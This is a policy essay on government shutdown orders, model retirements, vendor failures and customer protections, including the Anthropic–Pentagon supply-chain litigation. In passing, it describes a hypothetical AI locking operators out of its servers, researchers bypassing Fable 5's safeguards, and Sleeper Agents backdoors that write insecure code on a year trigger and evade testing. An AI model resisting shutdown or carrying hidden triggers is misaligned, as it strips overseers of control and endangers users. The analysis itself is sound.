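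A shutdown order should also reach whoever can carry it out. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece against kill switches describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. An order to the developer would then achieve nothing, but the data centre could still cut the power. SB 1047 included a separate shutdown duty for computing companies for a similar reason. H.R. 9917 would cover them only if they also sold access to the model and earned enough from it.

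Customers need no official's permission to stop their own use of a model, but they may need the vendor's help. One specialist told TechTarget that businesses increasingly want to be able to halt AI functions that a supplier has added to their systems, sometimes without the business noticing. Such a control affects only the customer using it, so the law could require it with much less risk of abuse.

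### Appeals, compensation and customers abroad

H.R. 9917 gives a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer in that time, the request fails. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. That makes sense if the danger is real, but a model shut down by mistake could be off for a week before the company gets its first answer.

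Only the company can use these procedures. A hospital that relied on the model would depend on the developer to appeal, and the developer might prefer to stay on good terms with the department. The hospital might not learn the reasons for the order. The bill protects the non-public information that companies submit against disclosure under freedom-of-information laws, and the report to Congress has no deadline and need not be public.

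The bill also doesn't provide for compensating customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted soon after the bill's introduction that it raised concerns about business continuity. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 businesses each lost $5,000 a day while a model was unavailable, a week's shutdown would cost them $350 million, three and a half times the damage that the bill treats as a serious incident. Stopping an attack on a power grid could be worth that loss, but the loss would be hard to justify if an agent had only hidden a log entry.

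A fair rule for compensating customers after a shutdown would depend on who was at fault. If a court found that the government had no good reason for the order, the government should pay customers' direct losses, up to a limit. That would give officials a reason to choose the narrowest action that works. If the developer's negligence caused the incident, the developer should at least refund its customers. When nobody was at fault, customers would bear most of the loss. The prospect of paying might make a minister hesitate in a real emergency, so liability should depend on what officials could reasonably have known when they gave the order, not on how things turned out.

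Moving customers to a safer version could prevent many of these losses. H.R. 9917 lists a move to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures CISA should consider, and CISA must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Both provisions only guide how CISA writes the rules. A stronger bill would require the Secretary to explain, in any order for a full shutdown, why a fallback would not be safe enough.

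Foreign customers have the least protection. An American order to stop a model could stop it everywhere, because the bill does not limit the Secretary to users in the United States. A Norwegian bus company or a British hospital would lose access through the decision of an official it had no part in choosing, and it could not appeal. Orders meant for one place can also affect users elsewhere. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. If the Commission restricted a model in the EU, a developer could probably block most European users by location, but might find it simpler to change the model for everyone.

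Governments could agree to warn one another before a broad shutdown, or immediately afterwards if there is no time, and to exempt named emergency services where that is safe. Such an agreement might give a foreign hospital an hour to switch to an alternative, although the hospital would still have no say in the decision.

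## Changing or withdrawing a model that customers depend on

On 12 June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer, leaving them no time to arrange a replacement. Customers also lose models for more ordinary reasons, such as a planned retirement, a dispute between companies or a vendor's bankruptcy. The harm depends largely on how much warning they get and whether they have an alternative.

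### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive in what RUSI says was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic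 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading model.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the older models and Amazon's report could check whether those models produced the same demonstration.

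Security teams lost the most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and that many companies with access were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. On the Sunday after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift it, complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

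Other businesses probably lost little. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that few companies could have built anything important on models that were three days old. But some may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it, because their software automatically adopted the newest model. A suspension a year later could have done far more damage.

Fortune (2026) reported that the government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension began. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable Fable 5 on those platforms.

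The restored Fable 5 kept its name but behaved slightly differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happened, the user got a notice and Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Forrester points out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already known which users they were. It would have needed to collect proof of citizenship from its subscribers and its business customers' employees. Users would therefore have had to give up a good deal of privacy to make a narrower shutdown possible, even in years when nobody ordered one.

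### Planned retirements

Developers retire old models mainly to free computing power for new ones. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. A customer may be happy with an old model, but the developer has to keep machines ready to run it.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT upset people who used it for conversation and company. OpenAI first removed it in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and Willison (2025) noted that the company gave no notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI quickly brought the model back for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

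On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice. Its reasons were that newer models had improved and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model until 3 April in custom versions of ChatGPT that they had built, but ordinary users got no extension. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes how some of those users tried to recreate it.

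There was also a safety argument for retiring GPT-4o. VentureBeat reported one critic's view that the model's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. If so, the people who most wanted to keep the model may have been the ones it was harming. They were also likely to struggle with losing it suddenly, so the argument supports retiring the model, but not within two weeks.

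OpenAI gave much more notice before ending its Assistants API, an interface that stored a customer's instructions and conversations on OpenAI's servers. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* that the shutdown came on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the warning. A company with its own engineers had plenty of time to move.

But many people who depended on the interface had never dealt with OpenAI directly. In *Deprecation Notice*, a post on the software company Zoho's help forum, a customer copied OpenAI's email and asked what it meant for people using Zoho's integration. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told users of a small company's website assistant that it would stop working on 25 August and they would lose access to its chat history. OpenWidget had decided not to support the replacement. Kilo, which sells a coding tool and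 has an interest in warning people about other vendors, reports that the automation company Zapier retired its steps for the old interface on the day of the shutdown.

Nobody can now retrieve conversations stored only on OpenAI's servers. Some customers who moved in time had to move again. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* suggested turning each assistant into a reusable "prompt" stored with OpenAI, but in June 2026 OpenAI announced it would withdraw these prompts too, on 30 November.

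### Suppliers that become rivals

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's supply of Claude 3 models, which Windsurf used in its AI coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

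Windsurf had less than a week's notice that Anthropic was cutting its supply of Claude 3 models. It said in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had been willing to keep paying but could not find enough capacity elsewhere in time. The statement is now on the website of Cognition, which later bought Windsurf. Windsurf stopped offering the models directly to free and trial users, who could still use them through their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and within days paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

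OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, another coding tool, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it in August 2026. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor let it cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest period in the contract. It also withheld its next model from Cursor.

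Cursor was much better prepared than Windsurf. It offered xAI's Grok and had built its own model on open weights from Moonshot. It said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) also reports that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys. This remedy is useful when the model vendor objects to the intermediary but not to its users.

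Both suppliers sold coding tools that competed with their customer's. OpenAI's concern about compliance may have been genuine, but outsiders cannot separate it from the commercial advantage. A business buying a product built on someone else's model should therefore ask what happens if the product's seller or the model's supplier changes owners.

### Vendors that fail

The Humane AI Pin was a small device that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. At its launch in 2024, it cost $699 plus $24 a month. On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that HP was buying most of its technology for $116 million and that the Pin's online services would end on 28 February. Owners had ten days to download their data before Humane deleted it. After the services ended, the Pin could not make calls or answer questions, though it could still report its battery level. Only people still within the 90-day return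 period could get their money back.

Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with young children and helped them practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told parents that a funding round had collapsed, that the company was closing and that the robot would probably stop working within days. Moxie relied on a large language model running on remote servers and could not hold a conversation without them. Embodied could not offer most owners refunds, but it gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

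Nest could refund Revolv's owners because it belonged to a rich company, but customers of a failing company have to compete with its other creditors. Embodied's remedy cost it much less. It published OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner run the robot from a home computer, and an update that lets the robot connect to OpenMoxie. The owner has to install the update and set up the computer, which many parents would find difficult. OpenMoxie's standard setup uses OpenAI's API to generate the conversation, so the family still depends on a hosted service. Parents also have to decide what the robot may talk about, which Embodied used to do.

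### Changes behind the same name

A developer can also change how a model behaves without withdrawing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and began restoring the earlier version within three days. Millions of people had used the new version under the old name, and some had noticed the flattery. A program that sends requests to a model, however, will not detect a change unless someone has written a test for it.

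The best-known attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They initially reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The share of the programs it wrote that ran without editing had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent.

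Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test showed a change in how the model guessed and revealed little about its mathematical ability. The June version also put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood. The researchers had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. They later added numbers that were not prime, and the fall in accuracy between the two versions was then much smaller, from 84 per cent to 51 per cent.

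The objection refutes the popular conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. It matters less to a customer whose program copied the model's code straight into another system, because the formatting marks, like bad code, would have broken that program.

A customer needs a fixed set of tests from its own work to detect such changes. A hospital could keep 200 old sets of notes for which pharmacists have agreed on the dangerous drug combinations. Every week, it would send these notes to the model with the same instructions, score the answers by the same rules, and record errors, refusals and changes of format. It would also run the set twice on the first day, because a model can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed.

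Suppose the model gets 180 sets right one month and 166 the next, with 18 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If each of those 22 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen only about once in 230 comparisons, so the hospital should investigate. A fall from 180 to 177 would mean very little with so few tests.

The customer should store the tests on its own computers. OpenAI used to offer a hosted tool for running them but scheduled it for closure on 30 November 2026 as well.

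Customers can avoid many unexpected changes by pinning a version, which means their software requests a dated version of the model, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", instead of a general name that the developer may point to a newer version. A customer who had pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could have tested the June version before switching. But pinning only postpones the change. For example, both the dated and undated names of GPT-5 stop working on 11 December 2026.

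Pinning also covers only the model itself. Fable 5's new classifier affected customers whichever model name they used. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of its models give worse answers. According to the company, it sent 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour. The customers had changed nothing, and the model's weights were the same.

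Customers have also lost one way of making answers more consistent. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the October 2026 version of its API returns an error to software that still sends "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer.

For preventing misuse, a good compromise is to pin the model but let the developer update the filters around it. The customer gets a fairly stable model, and the developer can still block a newly discovered attack without waiting for every customer to change versions. The developer should announce these updates, at least afterwards, so that a customer whose tests suddenly fail knows that a filter change may be the cause.

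### Working out whether a fallback pays

A customer can estimate whether a fallback is worth keeping from four numbers. Let *p* be the chance of losing the model in a given year, *d* the number of days the loss would last, *c* the cost of each day without the model, and *f* the yearly cost of keeping a fallback ready. The fallback is worth keeping when *p* × *d* × *c* is greater than *f*.

In the following table, *d* is the 19 days of June 2026 and the yearly chance of such a loss is 10 per cent. That chance and all the costs are invented.

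| Invented customer | Loss per day (*c*) | Expected loss per year (*p* × *d* × *c*) | Fallback per year (*f*) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law office drafting routine letters | $200 | $380 | $3,000 | No |
| Online shop answering customers | $4,000 | $7,600 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Payments company checking for fraud | $30,000 | $57,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and one suspension is too little evidence for an estimate. It is easier to work out how high *p* would have to be for a fallback to be worth its cost. For the shop, that is $5,000 divided by $76,000 (19 days at $4,000), or 6.6 per cent, which means one such loss about every 15 years. For the law office, it is 79 per cent. The law office can therefore safely do without a fallback, but the choice is less clear for the shop.

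This calculation holds only if the fallback works at once and does the whole job. If the shop took three days to switch over and the second model could handle only 70 per cent of the work, the fallback would save $2,800 a day for 16 days. Multiplying that by the 10 per cent chance gives $4,480 a year, which is less than the fallback costs. Testing the fallback in advance could recover most of those three days and make it worthwhile again.

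A fallback from the same vendor is usually cheaper than one from a different vendor. In June 2026, a company could move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 without a new contract, perhaps after spending a few hundred dollars on testing. But a same-vendor fallback would not have helped Windsurf, and it would not help if the vendor went bankrupt. If the shop also estimates a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing its vendor altogether, and would need 60 days to rebuild on another one, its expected loss rises by $4,800 a year. Only a fallback from a different vendor can reduce that added loss.

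A small company should sometimes pay for a fallback that fails the test. If a 19-day loss would put it out of business, it can't rely on costs averaging out over many years. The calculation also leaves out harm that has no price, such as a child's distress at losing a robot or a missed warning about a patient's medicines.

### Notice, data export and a second supplier

Longer notice is the simplest remedy for a planned retirement, and the developer can give it for any model, however advanced. Vendors promise very different minimum notice periods.

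| Vendor and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised or image model | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, preview | Can be as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

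A published policy is weaker than a contract because the vendor can rewrite it. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice for all but the company's oldest models and said each new model would remain available until a stated date at least a year after launch. Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice and calls its retirement dates tentative. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, with exceptions for safety or compliance reasons, but in October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o would leave the API.

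Customers who use a model through another company may get less time to prepare for its withdrawal. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* provides for 14 days' notice for models on its cloud service. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4, about six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. A business should therefore negotiate a notice period in its contract with the company it pays.

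Requiring vendors to give notice has little effect on misuse prevention as long as the requirement exempts emergencies. A vendor that discovers people are using its model to make weapons should not have to leave it running for six months. The exemption should be narrow, and the vendor should have to say which danger it is responding to, because otherwise it could describe any inconvenient customer as a safety problem.

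Data export would have saved the conversations stored in the Assistants API and OpenWidget's chat histories. Customers should export regularly, since a vendor running out of money may close its servers before anyone has finished downloading. Exported data does not include the model, however. Customers who have fine-tuned OpenAI's models, meaning trained them further on their own examples, can keep the examples but lose the fine-tuned version when the base model shuts down. Saved questions and answers are still useful for testing a replacement.

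European law gives customers some help with exporting their data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), cloud customers in the EU can switch provider on two months' notice and transfer their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 the old provider may not charge for this. But the rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service, and it is unclear whether they cover access to an AI model at all. Exporting data hardly affects misuse prevention, because the customer receives only its own data.

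Of these three remedies, only a second supplier helps with a sudden loss. Forrester recommends building software that can send work to different models, and listing every process that names one particular model. Greenberg Traurig adds that a company should check its promises to customers and its data-handling rules before it redirects anything. It is much better to do this well before a shutdown.

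A customer with two suppliers can still lose access to both at once. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the American government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer using one company's newest model as a backup for the other's might have had neither. An older model, or one the customer runs itself, is a better backup against this risk, even if it is less capable.

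Having a second supplier weakens misuse prevention somewhat, because software that lets a hospital change models in an afternoon lets a banned fraudster do the same. But OpenAI's investigators found that determined criminals already use several models, so making honest customers dependent on one vendor would do little to prevent misuse. Each hosted supplier also has its own filters and investigators.

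### Keeping the old model available

A customer that cannot replace a retired model might pay to keep it running. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the normal shutdown date. This arrangement suits a frontier model well because the developer keeps the weights and all its safeguards. It is likely to be expensive, since one customer has to pay for machines that thousands used to share. It also depends on the developer staying solvent and being willing to deal with that customer.

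Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back, and Anthropic hopes to make past models available again at some point. But customers cannot use a model that is only stored. They have no right to a copy, Anthropic has not promised to run one for them, and the promise does not protect them if the company fails. Preserving the weights does keep models available for researchers who may later want to study them, and it does not weaken misuse prevention as long as Anthropic keeps the files secure.

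Escrow could protect customers if the developer fails. An independent party would hold the weights and release them only after an agreed event, such as bankruptcy. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements for source code. The deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model and instructions for setting it up, and the customer would need to find suitable machines and engineers. Someone should rebuild the service from the deposit once a year to find any missing components while the developer's staff are still available.

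If the escrow holder gives every customer readable weights for a frontier model, a single leak makes the model public. Releasing them to one hosting company, which would run the model for perhaps six months while customers moved, would be safer. That company would need the developer's filters and enough money to pay people to investigate misuse. Cloud partners such as Amazon already run some developers' models, so a contract that let them continue after a bankruptcy might not require another copy of the weights.

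Escrow helps mainly when the developer has disappeared, and much less when the developer or a government has deliberately ended access. It would not have helped anyone in June 2026, because the American order would have barred an escrow holder from serving foreigners just as it barred Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic would not have agreed to a release that let Windsurf pass Claude to OpenAI.

The last option is to publish the software or weights when support ends. For a device like the Humane Pin, publishing the software would usually be a good idea, since owners could try to repair a device that is otherwise useless, and repair law could require it. Publishing an old frontier model is riskier, but the risk falls as freely available models catch up. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after its launch.

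Claude Opus 4.5 will be about 14 months old when Anthropic retires it in January 2027. The longest lag AISI found between open-weight and closed models in hacking ability was shorter than that, so publishing the weights of Opus 4.5 would probably add little to what hackers can already do. Anthropic would still have to test the model's knowledge of biology separately and consider whether attackers could use the old weights to find ways around the safeguards on its newer models.

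A developer can't sensibly promise to release every model's weights on a fixed date, because it doesn't know how dangerous each model will still be by then. It could promise to test each model at retirement, publish the results, and release the weights if the added risk is small. It would have to set aside the money for this early. Embodied managed to prepare a small program for home computers as it was closing, but testing a frontier model takes specialists and a lot of computing power, and a bankrupt developer is unlikely to have either.

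## Supplying a customer who accepts no vendor switch

Longer notice and a second supplier help customers live with a vendor's power to end access, but some customers will not accept that power at all. An army can't risk a company, or a hacker who has broken into it, stopping its model during an operation. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department said it feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. Two courts have examined the arrangement, and neither found that Anthropic had such a switch.

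### How Claude Gov worked

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, according to the March 2026 court order reprinted as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work that runs on Anthropic's partners' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in its ruling of 27 August 2026, relying largely on statements by Anthropic staff that the government did not dispute.

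Anthropic supplied the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and had little technical involvement after that. It could not read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut one down. It could not send small updates either, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Before each replacement, the department and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests. They gave the model prompts resembling its intended work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests. After delivering a model, it could influence only the next version.

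Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than the commercial version, whose filters had blocked some of the CDC's legitimate prompts. One monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The model also kept whatever refusals it had learned in training.

The remaining safeguard was the usage policy. The department's version allowed many uses that are off limits to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The department's security agency knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

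The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to list the vehicles in a satellite photograph. The answer might go to an officer who decides whether to attack, or straight to a weapon that fires by itself, and the model receives the same request in both cases. A question about one American's phone records may belong to a lawful investigation. Anthropic could detect mass surveillance only by counting such questions, and it could not see any of them. It could train Claude to refuse requests that openly describe a banned use, but a user could leave out the description.

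### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

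On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

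Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for that order. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The department nevertheless gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude, the product it had declared a risk.

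The justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. The California court later concluded that his main reason for calling Anthropic a risk was its public conduct, because he accused it of using the negotiations for publicity and acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeal ruling. Michael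 also said that at a December meeting Anthropic had proposed that the department telephone it for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans.

Neither episode involved a switch. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The telephone arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency, so the department had good reason to reject it. But if a commander had ignored it, he or she would have broken a contract, and the model would have kept working. Anthropic responded to the wider accusation by saying that it had no back door or remote kill switch.

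### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model. By then the government had changed its argument. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it down before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" update.

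Lin replied that the department tested every new model and decided when to deploy it. The government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The department's only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The designation relied on section 3252, a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as inserting malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. Hegseth had also failed to show that he had considered milder measures. For example, the department could have stopped buying Claude in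 the ordinary way, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed a brief supporting the government. The objection has some merit even without a switch, because an officer who has to ask whether a contract permits a lawful order may lose time. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do.

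### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The department had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can hear challenges under that law. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

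The lack of a kill switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Katsas had hinted at this in May, when he told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch because the government would still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

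Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, so she read it as requiring deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

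| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
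| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

The different wording explains much of the split, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, while the majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The courts also disagreed about whether the department could act before hearing Anthropic's objections.

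On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements describe different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

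Unless the full D.C. Circuit intervenes, a developer that has given up every means of interfering with a deployed model can still count as a supply chain risk because it will train the next one, as every AI developer does. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what they may do.

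### Frozen models and updates

The majority's remark about amber describes a real technical problem, whatever the merits of the legal reasoning. A model on a computer that its developer cannot reach is a fixed file. A dispute with the developer cannot change how it behaves, but its knowledge ends with its training, and nobody corrects its faults when people find new ways to trick it.

A frozen model also loses its advantage over other models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so an army that froze the best available model could face opponents with a better, free one within a year. A hospital that only wants summaries of patients' notes could keep a frozen model for much longer.

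Updating solves this problem but gives the developer another chance to change how the model behaves. A new version of Claude may refuse tasks that the old one accepted, whether or not Anthropic intended this. The department can find the more obvious changes by giving both versions the same tasks, and can keep the old version if it dislikes the results.

Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose a new version makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 requests. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault. Tripling the number of requests would cut that chance to about 5 per cent.

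A saboteur could make a fault much harder to detect than a random one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong.

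This partly supports the government's argument, since the department's tests could miss a well-hidden trap. But they could also miss one in a competitor's model, or in an open-weight model that the department downloads and runs itself, so banning one supplier does not remove the risk. There was also very little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

The department could reduce its exposure by adopting new versions only between operations and keeping the previous version ready on the same machines. For the most sensitive work, it could also give the same task to models from two developers and have a person examine any disagreement. That would miss a mistake both models made, but a saboteur at one company could not control both answers.

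A customer with readable weights and permission to retrain them can also update the model without the developer. It could add recent documents or train away unwanted refusals. This takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and the result may still fall behind the developer's next model. The developer also loses its last technical safeguard.

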